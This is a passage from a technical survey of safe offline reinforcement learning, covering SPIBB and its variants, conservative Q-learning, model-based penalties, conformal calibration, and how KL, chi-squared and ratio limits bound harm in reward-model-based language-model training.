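The ICU-Sepsis intensive-care benchmark shows why the two policies' values must be subtracted within each model before taking the worst case. The best policy that uses only well-recorded treatments has a much higher worst-case value than the clinicians' policy, so an algorithm that maximizes worst-case value would choose it. But the clinicians' policy does slightly better in models where the rare treatments are excellent. The new policy's worst difference is therefore about −0.017, so the clinicians' policy is kept. A hospital willing to accept a loss of up to $\zeta = 0.02$ could still switch.

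Petrik and his coauthors proved that this optimization is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. They proposed approximations instead. Laroche and colleagues report that one of these assumes the baseline's transition probabilities contain no error, and that its safety test consistently rejected the new policy in their experiments. A simpler approximation, the *reward-adjusted MDP*, subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the reward of a state–action pair with $n$ records.

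### Copying the baseline where records are scarce

Laroche and colleagues avoid the hard optimization by restricting which policies the algorithm may consider. Their method, *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB), works as follows:

1. Count how often each state–action pair occurs in the records.
2. Mark a pair as rare if its count is below a threshold $N_\wedge$.
3. For every rare pair, copy the baseline's probability of taking that action.
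4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.
5. Re-estimate the values under the new policy, using a model fitted to the recorded frequencies, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

They illustrate step 4 with a state in which the first and last of four actions are rare:

| Action | Records | Estimated value | Baseline | SPIBB | Variant without a proof |
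|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | Enough | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Enough | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Rare | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 has the highest estimate, but that estimate is unreliable, so SPIBB keeps the action's probability at 0.2. It also keeps action 1's probability unchanged, even though action 1 looks like the worst choice. The variant in the last column can lower a rare action's probability but never raise it, so it drops action 1.

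For a problem with $S$ states, $A$ actions and returns no larger than $V_{\max}$ in absolute value, Laroche and colleagues prove that SPIBB satisfies the safety condition with

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge} \ln \frac{2\,S A\, 2^{S}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big( \hat J(\hat\pi) - \hat J(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}) \big).$$

The last term is the improvement the fitted model predicts, which offsets part of the possible loss. The square root bounds the error in the estimated next-state probabilities for any state-action pair with at least $N_\wedge$ records. These errors accumulate over about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and the comparison includes a separate error for each of the two policies.

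The fitted model could be badly wrong for rare pairs, so the proof handles them differently. It treats a run of rare actions copied from the baseline as part of the outcome of the last well-recorded action before the run. Because the baseline generated the records, such runs occur in the data about as often as they will under the new policy, and the proof doesn't require an accurate estimate for each rare pair. This is why the theorem requires the baseline and the behavior policy to be the same.

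### How many records the theorem requires

Before introducing SPIBB, Laroche and colleagues give a condition, based on Petrik's work, under which no copying is necessary. If every state–action pair has at least

$$N_\wedge = \frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2 (1-\gamma)^2} \ln \frac{2\,S A\, 2^{S}}{\delta}$$

records, the best policy in the fitted model is safe with margin $\zeta$. Take 25 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.95$, $V_{\max} = 1$, $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The fraction equals 320,000 and the logarithm about 25.6, so each pair needs about 8.2 million records. For all 100 pairs together, that makes 820 million.

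SPIBB needs enough records only for the state-action pairs where it changes the policy. But solving its theorem for the threshold gives a constant of 32 instead of 8, so each of those pairs needs about 33 million records if predicted improvement is not counted.

The experiments on a problem of this size used thresholds from 5 to 100. At a threshold of 20, the first term of the theorem's bound is 128, although no policy can earn more than 1. At 100, the term is still 57. The bound falls below 1 only when the threshold exceeds about 328,000. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a threshold of 20 is safe, and only experiments can justify using it.

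### What happened in 100,000 runs

In the main experiment, an agent has to travel from one corner of a 5-by-5 grid to the opposite one. It moves in the intended direction 75% of the time and slips in another direction otherwise. The baseline policy has a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated a dataset, trained a policy on it with each algorithm, and computed each policy's value. They repeated this 100,000 times. Dataset sizes ranged from 10 to 10,000 episodes. They report both the mean and the average over the worst 1% of runs, because an algorithm can do well on average but occasionally produce a disastrous policy.

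Ordinary reinforcement learning, which optimizes the fitted model without caution, beat the baseline on average, but its worst runs were far below it, sometimes even with very large datasets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large dataset may contain them only once or twice. In its worst 1% of runs, SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline, except that it fell slightly below it with low thresholds and only 10 episodes. A threshold of 20 made SPIBB more cautious, but it was still nearly optimal on large datasets.

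The reward-adjusted MDP was among the best on average, but only with a carefully chosen penalty. The theoretical penalty is about $100/\sqrt{n}$, while the best setting was $0.003/\sqrt{n}$, more than 30,000 times smaller. With a coefficient of 0.004, the agent avoided the area around the goal, where records were scarce, and with 0.002 the penalty made almost no difference. Even the best setting produced some catastrophic policies on small datasets.

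The variant without a proof did better than SPIBB both on average and in the worst runs. This is likely because a competent baseline tends to avoid bad actions, so dropping rare actions with low estimates is usually right. When the data came from a random policy instead, the original SPIBB did slightly better. With that data, neither version was completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and there were at most 20 episodes.

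Whether copying the baseline is worthwhile also depends on how good the baseline is. A second experiment used randomly generated environments with 50 states. Ordinary reinforcement learning and the reward-adjusted MDP easily beat a poor baseline, even in their worst runs, while SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. With a baseline close to optimal, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe in the worst 1% of runs.

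### A safety proof that failed

SPIBB treats a pair with 19 records completely differently from one with 20 if the threshold is 20. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a budget. In every state, the new policy has to satisfy

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\, \big| \pi(a \mid s) - \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(a \mid s) \big| \le \epsilon ,$$

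where $e(s,a)$ is an error bound that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of records. Suppose $e$ is 0.1 for an action with 100 records and 0.5 for one with four, and the budget is 0.3. Shifting probability from the first action to the second costs 0.6 per unit, so the algorithm can shift at most 0.5. Between two actions with 100 records each, it can shift everything.

This method, Soft-SPIBB, outperformed SPIBB in average and worst-case results, and Nadjahi and colleagues presented it as provably safe. Their proof for the practical algorithms assumes that uncertainty doesn't grow too quickly from one step to the next: the expected error bound at the next state–action pair must be less than $1/\gamma$ times the current one.

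*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that this assumption fails even in a simple case. If an action leads to $n$ possible states with equal probability, the records of that action are divided among those states, so their average error bound is at least $\sqrt{n}$ times the bound for the action itself. For any discount factor above about 0.71, two such states are enough to violate the assumption. In tests on the random environments that Nadjahi and colleagues had used, Scholl and colleagues found no combination of baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption everywhere when the discount factor was above 0.6.

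The counterexample invalidates the proof but does not show that the algorithm performs badly. Scholl and colleagues repaired the method by requiring the new policy to look at least as good as the baseline in every state, judged by the recorded returns. This let them prove a bound but slightly lowered average performance. The best SPIBB algorithm in their experiments was again one without a proof. It counts only increases in an action's probability against its budget.

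Over 10,000 runs on each of two benchmarks, algorithms that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions generally did better on average than algorithms that restrict the policy. When data were scarce, however, the algorithms that restrict the policy did better in the worst 1% of runs. A hospital worried about a single bad deployment should therefore give more weight to the worst runs when choosing between these forms of pessimism.

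The proven bounds were less encouraging. In one benchmark, with 25 states and 5 actions, an agent has to keep a boat close to a waterfall without going over. The baseline's value was 29.5, and the researchers asked for a guarantee of at least 21.5. To guarantee that, SPIBB's formula requires a threshold of about 2.1 million records per state-action pair. (Scholl and colleagues print 1,832,114, which corresponds to a failure probability of 0.95, not the 0.05 they intended.) The researchers left SPIBB out of the test because it would have returned the baseline every time. With a million recorded steps, the repaired Soft-SPIBB reached 35.4 in its worst 1% of runs when it used an error bound that accounts for variance, and 32.1 with Hoeffding's inequality, but its guarantee was still 21.5 in both cases. An algorithm that subtracts a multiple of each value's estimated standard deviation reached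 38.0 with a bound of 37.6, but that bound assumes a normal distribution and ignores correlations between estimates.

### Getting more from the same records

Much of SPIBB's appetite for data comes from the factor $2^S$ inside the logarithm, which allows for an action that could lead to any state. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, remove it by rewriting each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions: did the patient move to state 1, and if not, to state 2, and so on. Every question has only two answers, so its probability is easier to bound. The rewriting happens only in the proof, and the algorithm stays the same. The logarithm becomes

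$$\ln \frac{8 S^2 A^2}{\delta},$$

and the required count therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. In the 25-state example, the threshold falls from about 33 million to 18 million. With 713 states and 25 actions, the size of ICU-Sepsis, it would fall from about 650 million to 32 million. These are still impossible numbers, and Wienhöft and colleagues say so themselves. They also derive a somewhat tighter bound from the beta distribution.

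An experiment compared SPIBB with the new method at thresholds for which their theorems allow the same loss. The SPIBB threshold was small, and the new theorem allowed the same loss at a lower one. With the beta bound, the policy started to improve on the baseline in the grid problem with about half as much data. The allowed loss was still too large to be informative, so the experiment shows a gain in data efficiency under an equally weak guarantee.

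Knowledge about the problem can reduce the data required by much more. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) consider cases where certain probabilities are known to be equal, though their values are unknown. If a robot's wheel slips with the same probability everywhere, records from every location can contribute to one estimate. They also discard any action whose best possible outcome is worse than what another action guarantees, since it cannot be optimal whatever the probabilities are. In their benchmarks, pooling and discarding each reduced the data required by about a factor of 100 where the problem had a suitable structure.

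However, pooling lets a single wrong estimate affect many decisions at once. In three of the five environments, some of the 1,024 runs ended below the baseline. These losses were more severe than with ordinary SPIBB, though a higher threshold reduced them. Engelen and colleagues note that all the losses were within the allowed margin, but in one environment, a simulated taxi, that margin was about 2,895, so staying within it is weak evidence of safety. The method also depends on the pooled probabilities actually being equal. If the wheel slips more on wet floors, extra records from dry ones will make the algorithm more confident in a wrong estimate.

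### Deferring to the baseline, and shielding against it

When a doctor is available, an algorithm can leave uncertain cases to her. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, study a single choice between two treatments where the policy may also abstain. Their algorithm finds the policy that looks best on half of the data and all policies that look nearly as good. It then modifies each of these policies to abstain wherever it disagrees with the best-looking one, and uses the other half of the data to select one of the modified policies.

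For the analysis, a policy that abstains earns the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus $p$. With high probability, its loss against the best policy in the class that always chooses is then at most a constant times

$$\frac{d \ln(n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{p\, n\, \kappa^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of patients, $d$ measures how flexible the class of policies is, and $\kappa$ is the lowest probability with which any patient could have received either treatment. Apart from the logarithm, this bound shrinks as $1/n$, whereas without the bonus the general rate is the slower $1/\sqrt{n}$.

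A hospital gets the bonus in practice only if its doctors do better than a coin toss on the cases returned to them. If they are better by one percentage point, $p$ is 0.01 and the bound is 100 times larger than at $p = 1$. If some patients had only a 1% chance of receiving one of the treatments, the factor $\kappa^2$ multiplies the bound by 10,000. SPIBB was designed for such rarely tried actions. Sawarni and colleagues also assume that no unrecorded factor affects both treatment and outcome. They apply the same algorithm to safe policy improvement, using the baseline as the default for uncertain cases.

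Deferring to the baseline and copying it both assume that the baseline is acceptable. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that SPIBB's guarantee only compares the new policy with the baseline and does not limit how often the new policy reaches a dangerous state. They add a *shield*, which removes actions that are too risky before SPIBB optimizes the policy. The designer lists the unsafe states, the target states and the possible transitions. The algorithm uses the records to compute an interval for each transition probability. For each action, it then calculates the lowest probability, within those intervals, of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state, assuming the best decisions afterward. The shield forbids the action if this probability is below a chosen level.

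The intervals can be wide. For 400 possible transitions and a total failure probability of 5%, 100 records of an action give an interval that extends 0.22 on either side of each estimate. If 2% of those records ended in an unsafe state, the shield must allow for a risk of up to 24%. With 10,000 records, the interval extends only 0.022 on either side. In experiments on four benchmarks, Galesloot and colleagues found that shielding usually prevented unsafe policies and improved both average and worst-case performance, particularly when data were scarce.

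The shield accounts only for the risk from the current state onward. If it permits a 5% risk and the agent takes that risk ten times in a row, the total risk may reach 40%. Galesloot and colleagues accept this limitation to keep the computation manageable. The designer also has to know which states are unsafe, because the shield doesn't protect against dangers the designer hasn't specified.

### Beyond small tables of states

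SPIBB's theorem requires a count for every state–action pair, but a robot with continuous position and speed may never visit exactly the same state twice. Laroche and colleagues therefore also tested a neural-network version on a simulated helicopter, using approximate counts based on how close a state is to those in the dataset. Over 300 runs with datasets of 10,000 to 30,000 steps, ordinary deep Q-learning did worse than the baseline on average and earned the lowest possible score in its worst 10% of runs. With a threshold of 8 or more, the SPIBB version beat the baseline both on average and in the worst 10% of runs. The theorem doesn't cover these approximate counts, and how useful they are depends on nearby states behaving alike.

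Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, extend the theory to neural networks in a different setting, where the agent continues to collect data as it learns. The agent trains a *world model*, which predicts rewards and next states, and keeps each new policy close to the current one. The paper proves that the policy improves steadily if these updates are small enough, and it relates the model's prediction errors to how well it represents states. On a benchmark of 57 Atari games, the algorithm matched or exceeded PPO, a standard method that also limits the size of updates. An Atari agent can discover a harmful update by playing another game, but a hospital that learns only from old records would have to treat patients to discover one.

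## Do the guarantees survive in deep offline reinforcement learning?

Most deep offline algorithms train a neural network to estimate the *Q-function*, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterward. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, training moves the estimate $Q(s,a)$ toward the target

$$r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\left[ Q(s',a') \right].$$

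The records contain $s'$, but $a'$ is whatever the policy in training would do there. If nobody took that action in a similar state, its estimated value is an extrapolation that the data can't correct. The policy then shifts toward actions with high estimates, some of which are wrong, and those errors enter the next round of targets. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an overestimate of 1 point at every step adds up to 100 points. The error can grow much faster because all the estimates depend on the same network weights, so raising one estimate can also raise the target it is supposed to match.

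Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far predicted values exceeded true ones on three datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark of simulated robots. All three datasets used the hopper, a one-legged robot. A common safeguard against overestimation is to train several networks and use the lowest estimate. With two networks, the predictions were still too high by between 3.7 million and 26 trillion points. With 20 networks, the excess was between about 2,500 and 885,000 points. For comparison, the best agents in these experiments earned about 3,600 points per episode.

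### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues' remedy, *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), adds two terms to the usual training loss:

$$\min_Q \; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[ \underbrace{\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}_{\text{lowers high estimates}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat\pi_\beta}\left[Q(s,a)\right]}_{\text{raises recorded actions}} \Big] + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[ \left( Q(s,a) - \text{target} \right)^2 \right]}_{\text{fits the recorded steps}}$$

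Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\hat\pi_\beta$ gives the recorded frequency of each action, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. The first term is close to the highest estimate in the state. If the only recorded action has an estimate of 5 and an unrecorded one has 10, the bracket is about 5.0. It falls to 0.7 if training lowers the unrecorded action's estimate to 5.

The main theorem covers a version in which the first term is the average estimate under the current policy. If the estimates are stored in a table, each update then lowers the target for action $a$ by

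$$\alpha \left( \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1 \right).$$

For an action that makes up 1% of the records and half of the new policy's choices, the reduction is $49\alpha$. An action that the new policy chooses less often than it appears in the records gets a higher target. Averaged over the new policy's choices, the reduction is $\alpha$ times the *chi-squared divergence* between the two policies, as *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. Like the KL penalty, the reduction does not depend on the number of records. The paper also found that CQL's scores on two robot tasks fell as the proportion of random behavior in the data rose.

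The theorem says that with high probability the estimated value of the policy is a lower bound in every recorded state if

$$\alpha > \frac{C R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, \max_s \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}\; \chi^2(s)},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $n(s)$ is the number of records of state $s$, $\chi^2(s)$ is the divergence there, and $C$ reflects how random the environment is and how much confidence we want. Take $C R_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and 100 records of every state, with two actions in each. If the policy raises an action from 1% to 50% everywhere, $\alpha$ must exceed 0.41. If it raises the action only to 2%, $\alpha$ must exceed 990, because the penalty has almost vanished while the sampling error remains. A policy that matches the records exactly has no penalty at all, so no $\alpha$ satisfies the condition.

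The proof also assumes that every available action occurs in every recorded state. Kumar and colleagues extend it to linear models and some neural networks, and prove a baseline guarantee for the tabular version. They leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

Kumar and colleagues' program differs from the theorem. For robots with continuous actions, it estimates the first term of the loss from 10 random actions and 10 of the policy's own. It also adjusts $\alpha$ automatically to keep the bracket near a threshold. With a threshold of 2, $\alpha$ sometimes rose into the millions and estimates fell to about minus one million. With a threshold of 10, estimates on data from human demonstrations sometimes exceeded one million, while a threshold of 5 gave lower bounds. They chose the threshold by looking at the estimates on recorded data. This can be done offline, but it mainly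 detects gross failures.

On the three hopper datasets, the tuned program underestimated the true value by 7 to 43 points. A version without the second term underestimated it by 23 to 157 points, which fits the warning in the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that this simpler penalty tends to be too conservative. The lower bound held in these tests, but the settings that made it hold did not come from the theorem.

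### Learned models and recorded actions

Another approach is to learn a simulator from the records and train the policy inside it. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty from each simulated reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

If $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as the simulator's error for every state and action, and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's return in the penalized simulator is a lower bound on its real return. But nobody can calculate the error without knowing the real transition probabilities, as *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) adds that the bound involves the policy's true value function, which is also unknown.

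MOPO's implementation trains an ensemble of networks that each predict the next state and a standard deviation, and it uses the largest standard deviation as $u$. This mostly measures how random the networks expect the outcome to be. If they all confidently predict the same wrong outcome, the penalty is small when it should be large. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that calibrated uncertainty and the right $\lambda$ should in theory lead only to safe improvements, but that in practice MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the data include expert behavior.

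In MOReL, a related method, the simulator sends the agent to a heavily penalized state that it can never leave wherever the model error exceeds a threshold (*Offline Learning for Planning*, 2020). The guarantee is informative if the model is accurate elsewhere and the best policy stays out of the unknown region for a long time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, entering that region at step 500 affects less than 1% of the discounted future, but entering at step 100 affects 37%. The implementation again has to use disagreement among networks in place of the true error.

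Some methods avoid unrecorded actions. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) describes a popular one, *implicit Q-learning* (IQL), which estimates a state's value from the recorded actions alone. It uses an *expectile*, a kind of average that gives weight $\tau$ to values above it and $1-\tau$ to values below. If a state has two equally common recorded actions, worth 0 and 10, the expectile is 5 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 9 at $\tau = 0.9$. A high $\tau$ therefore approximates the value of the best recorded action without evaluating unrecorded actions. However, keeping the policy near the recorded actions doesn't always keep the estimates accurate. In Kumar and colleagues' test, BEAR, a method that does this, overestimated the value of one hopper policy by about 1,400 points.

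### Theorems and programs compared

| Method | What the theorem assumes | What the program uses |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic value iteration | Error bars that hold for every action at once | Disagreement between networks, in deep versions |
| CQL | A table of estimates, known counts and a large enough $\alpha$ | A neural network, sampled actions and a tuned threshold |
| MOPO | An upper bound on the model's error everywhere | The largest standard deviation in an ensemble |
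| MOReL | A known region where the model is accurate | A region where an ensemble agrees |

A "lower confidence bound" may have little to do with confidence. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) average two networks' estimates and subtract half the gap between them, which gives the lower of the two estimates. If both networks predict 500 and the true value is 100, the error bar is zero and the "lower bound" is 500. Subtracting the gap may still improve training, and Zhang and colleagues report that it helps two existing algorithms, but it isn't based on a probability of error.

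A larger network would not be enough to restore the guarantees. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, surveys results for linear models, which are easier to analyze. Even if the model can represent the correct values of every policy and the data cover every policy, some problems require an impractical amount of data when the data record separate steps rather than complete episodes. Recording complete episodes removes this obstacle, but only if the data still cover every policy.

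The weight of the penalty also has to be chosen. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tuned each algorithm's pessimism separately for every dataset and reward. They tried up to four settings, ran the resulting robot policies in the simulator, and kept the setting with the best true score. For ATAC, an algorithm with proven pessimism, the chosen settings ranged from 0.1 to 100. A hospital using this procedure would have to try up to four policies on patients.

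### Agents that learned from the wrong reward

Li and colleagues tested how much of an offline agent's success comes from its reward. They trained about 16,000 agents, replacing the true reward in many of the datasets with zeros, random numbers or its negative. The hopper's true reward is mainly for staying upright and moving forward, so an agent trained on the negative reward should learn to fall over at once.

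It often did the opposite. In one dataset of mediocre behavior, the recorded episodes lasted 457 steps on average, out of a maximum of 1,000. Agents that copied the data lasted 541 steps. ATAC agents lasted 808 steps when trained with the true reward and 998 when trained with the negative reward.

Both the data and the algorithm contribute to this result. The hopper's episodes end when it falls, and in this dataset the score is almost proportional to the length of the episode. For the wrong-reward runs, Li and colleagues also removed the final steps, in which the robot falls, so the data contain no falls. A sufficiently pessimistic agent treats anything outside the data as worse than any recorded reward, so it keeps hopping even when each hop lowers its score. Li and colleagues call this a *survival instinct*. They prove that such an agent performs nearly as well as the best policy if two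 conditions hold. The data must cover the best policy, and every policy that stays within the data and does well on the wrong reward must also do well on the true one.

The result depends heavily on the dataset and the algorithm, as CQL's scores show. On this scale a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100:

| Dataset | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
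| Hopper, medium | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Walker, medium | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Cheetah, medium | 57.2 | – | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 |

The cheetah's episodes all have the same length because falling does not end them, and agents trained with wrong rewards did about as well as agents that copied the data. The two-legged walker's low scores are probably due less to the wrong rewards than to the lack of falls in the data, since CQL also failed there with the true reward. ATAC stayed upright on the same walker data with every reward.

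High scores are therefore weak evidence that an algorithm's value estimates are right. On the hopper data, CQL scored 85 with the true reward and 89 with the reward reversed. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers also report scores with wrong rewards, to separate the effect of the reward from that of the data. On the cheetah data, for example, the reward accounts for the rise from about 43 to 57.

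Li and colleagues used true scores to choose the settings for the wrong-reward agents as well, which complicates these results. One algorithm scored 101 with random rewards in the two tuning runs but only 59 in ten new runs, as we would expect from the optimizer's curse. Choosing settings this way can exaggerate the effect, but it is unlikely to explain agents that hop for nearly 1,000 steps in run after run.

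Their theory also implies that if the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy stays within the data, a pessimistic agent will very probably stay safe. To test this, they removed every unsafe step from 16 datasets of simulated robots. ATAC stayed within the benchmark's safety limit on nine datasets but exceeded it on the other seven, by a factor of six in the worst case. This happened even though the researchers had picked the best of four settings using the policies' actual results.

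A survival instinct can also cause an agent to reproduce flaws in its data. Li and colleagues warn that an agent may learn racial or gender bias this way, and that relabeling the rewards will not easily correct it.

### Calibrating the penalty

If ensemble disagreement has no fixed relation to error, one could measure the relation on records kept out of training. Upadhyay does this with *conformal prediction*, a method that turns past errors into a bound on the next one. His algorithm, UNIQ, works as follows:

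1. Hold back 20% of the recorded steps.
2. For each of these, calculate the inconsistency $\left| r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) \right|$, where $V$ is the average value estimate of an ensemble.
3. Find the level $\hat q$ that a chosen share $1-\delta$ of the inconsistencies stay below.
4. Divide the ensemble's disagreement in each state by $\hat q$, and use a lower, more cautious expectile where the result is high.

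With 99 held-back steps and $\delta = 0.1$, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest inconsistency. If a new step is *exchangeable* with the held-back ones, meaning that their order carries no information, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Its inconsistency is then at most $\hat q$ with probability at least 90%. This requires no assumption about the network or the shape of the error distribution.

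But the bound applies to inconsistency between successive estimates, and estimates can be consistent but wrong. If $V$ is 50 points too high in every state, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the inconsistency changes by at most 0.5. Upadhyay also states that disagreement will exceed $\hat q$ with probability at most $\delta$ in states like those in the data. The proof relies on an observed correlation between disagreement and inconsistency, so conformal prediction does not guarantee this limit.

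On nine D4RL tasks, UNIQ reports an average score of 85.2, compared with published averages of 81.6 for IQL and 92.9 for EDAC, which uses about ten times as much memory. UNIQ's main scores may come from the best moments of training. The results table labels them "best", while the text calls them averages over three runs. On one hopper dataset the main score is 101.6, but a separate experiment reports 59.3 for the first run. For all three runs to average 101.6, the other two would have had to average about 123, far above expert level. Over the four tasks in that experiment, UNIQ averaged 59.4 in a single run, below IQL's published 73.5 for the same tasks.

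Those single runs do suggest that the scaling matters. Without it, the score on that hopper dataset fell from 59.3 to 16.1. But calibration hasn't removed the need to tune pessimism. UNIQ has a second penalty, a multiple of the disagreement, and Upadhyay sets its weight for each task using held-out data. On the hopper dataset he set the weight to zero, and a weight of 1 reduced the score to 13.7.

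The guarantee also weakens during training. The ensemble's errors change as it is updated, and Upadhyay says that coverage holds only at the time of calibration. The held-back steps also influence training through $\hat q$, so they gradually stop being equivalent to fresh data.

Policy-induced shift causes a larger problem at deployment. Suppose the 10% of steps that exceed $\hat q$ all come from one kind of state, which makes up 10% of the records. If the new policy spends half its time in such states, the bound fails half the time, even though it was perfectly calibrated on the old data. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this by reweighting the held-back steps, much as importance sampling does. But the weights have to be estimated, and no weighting helps with a state that the records don't contain.

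## How much harm can a KL limit rule out?

The usual objective for training a language model against a learned reward is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the best policy under this objective has an exact formula, which *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives in an equivalent form:

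$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[ e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \right].$$

Training multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference gives one response 1% of the time, and that response has a reward of 1 while all others have 0. The best policy gives it 60% of the time at $\beta = 0.2$ and 99.6% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

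Two responses with the same reward keep their relative odds, so a harmful response becomes more likely relative to the others only if the reward model scores it higher. The danger is that the reward model will do this by mistake.

### Three bounds

For a fixed prompt, let $h(y)$ be the harm that response $y$ does, or the amount by which the reward model overrates it, and let $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ be the ratio of its probabilities under the new and reference policies. The average harm under the new policy is then $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w h]$, an average over the reference policy's responses, so any limit on $w$ bounds the average harm.

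The simplest limit is a cap. If $w$ never exceeds $C$ and $h$ is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] \le C\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[h].$$

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[(w-1)^2]$, limits the ratio only on average. Since $w$ averages 1 under the reference, the increase in harm equals $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[(w-1)(h - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[h])]$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the root mean squares of its two factors, then gives

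$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] \le \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[h] + \sqrt{\chi^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{ref}}(h)}.$$

For KL, the bound follows from the formula for the best policy. Use $\lambda h$ as the reward, with $\lambda > 0$ and $\beta = 1$. Substituting the best policy into the objective gives $\ln Z$, and no other policy can score higher, so $\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] - \mathrm{KL} \le \ln \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{\lambda h}]$. Rearranging gives the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

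$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[ e^{\lambda h} \right]}{\lambda}.$$

The cap requires only that harm has a finite average under the reference, and the chi-squared bound requires a finite variance. The KL bound requires a finite average of $e^{\lambda h}$ for some $\lambda > 0$. If very large harms are too common under the reference, that average is infinite for every such $\lambda$ and the KL bound gives no limit on harm.

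### A one-in-a-million event

The three limits all bound *Rényi divergences*, a family of distances. The logarithm of the largest ratio has order infinity, $\ln(1+\chi^2)$ has order 2, and KL has order 1. Capping each at $\ln 2$ caps the largest ratio at 2, the chi-squared divergence at 1 and the KL divergence at 0.69 nats.

Suppose the reference causes some harmful event with probability $p = 10^{-6}$, and the new policy causes it with probability $q$. The new policy reaches a given $q$ with the least divergence if it multiplies the probability of every response that causes the event by $q/p$ and the probability of every other response by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. The highest possible $q$ under each limit is as follows.

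- With the cap, $q = 2p$, or two in a million.
- With chi-squared, $(q-p)^2 / (p(1-p)) = 1$, so $q = p + \sqrt{p(1-p)} \approx 0.001$, or 0.1%.
- With KL, $q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} = \ln 2$, which gives $q \approx 0.0682$, or 6.8%. To check, $0.0682 \times \ln 68{,}200 + 0.9318 \times \ln 0.9318 = 0.759 - 0.066 = 0.693$.

The differences are smaller for a common event:

| Limit | What must be finite under the reference | Event at 1% can reach | Event at one in a million can reach |
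|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio at most 2 | Average harm | 2% | 0.0002% |
| Chi-squared at most 1 | Variance of harm | 11% | 0.1% |
| KL at most 0.69 nats | Average of $e^{\lambda h}$ | 28% | 6.8% |

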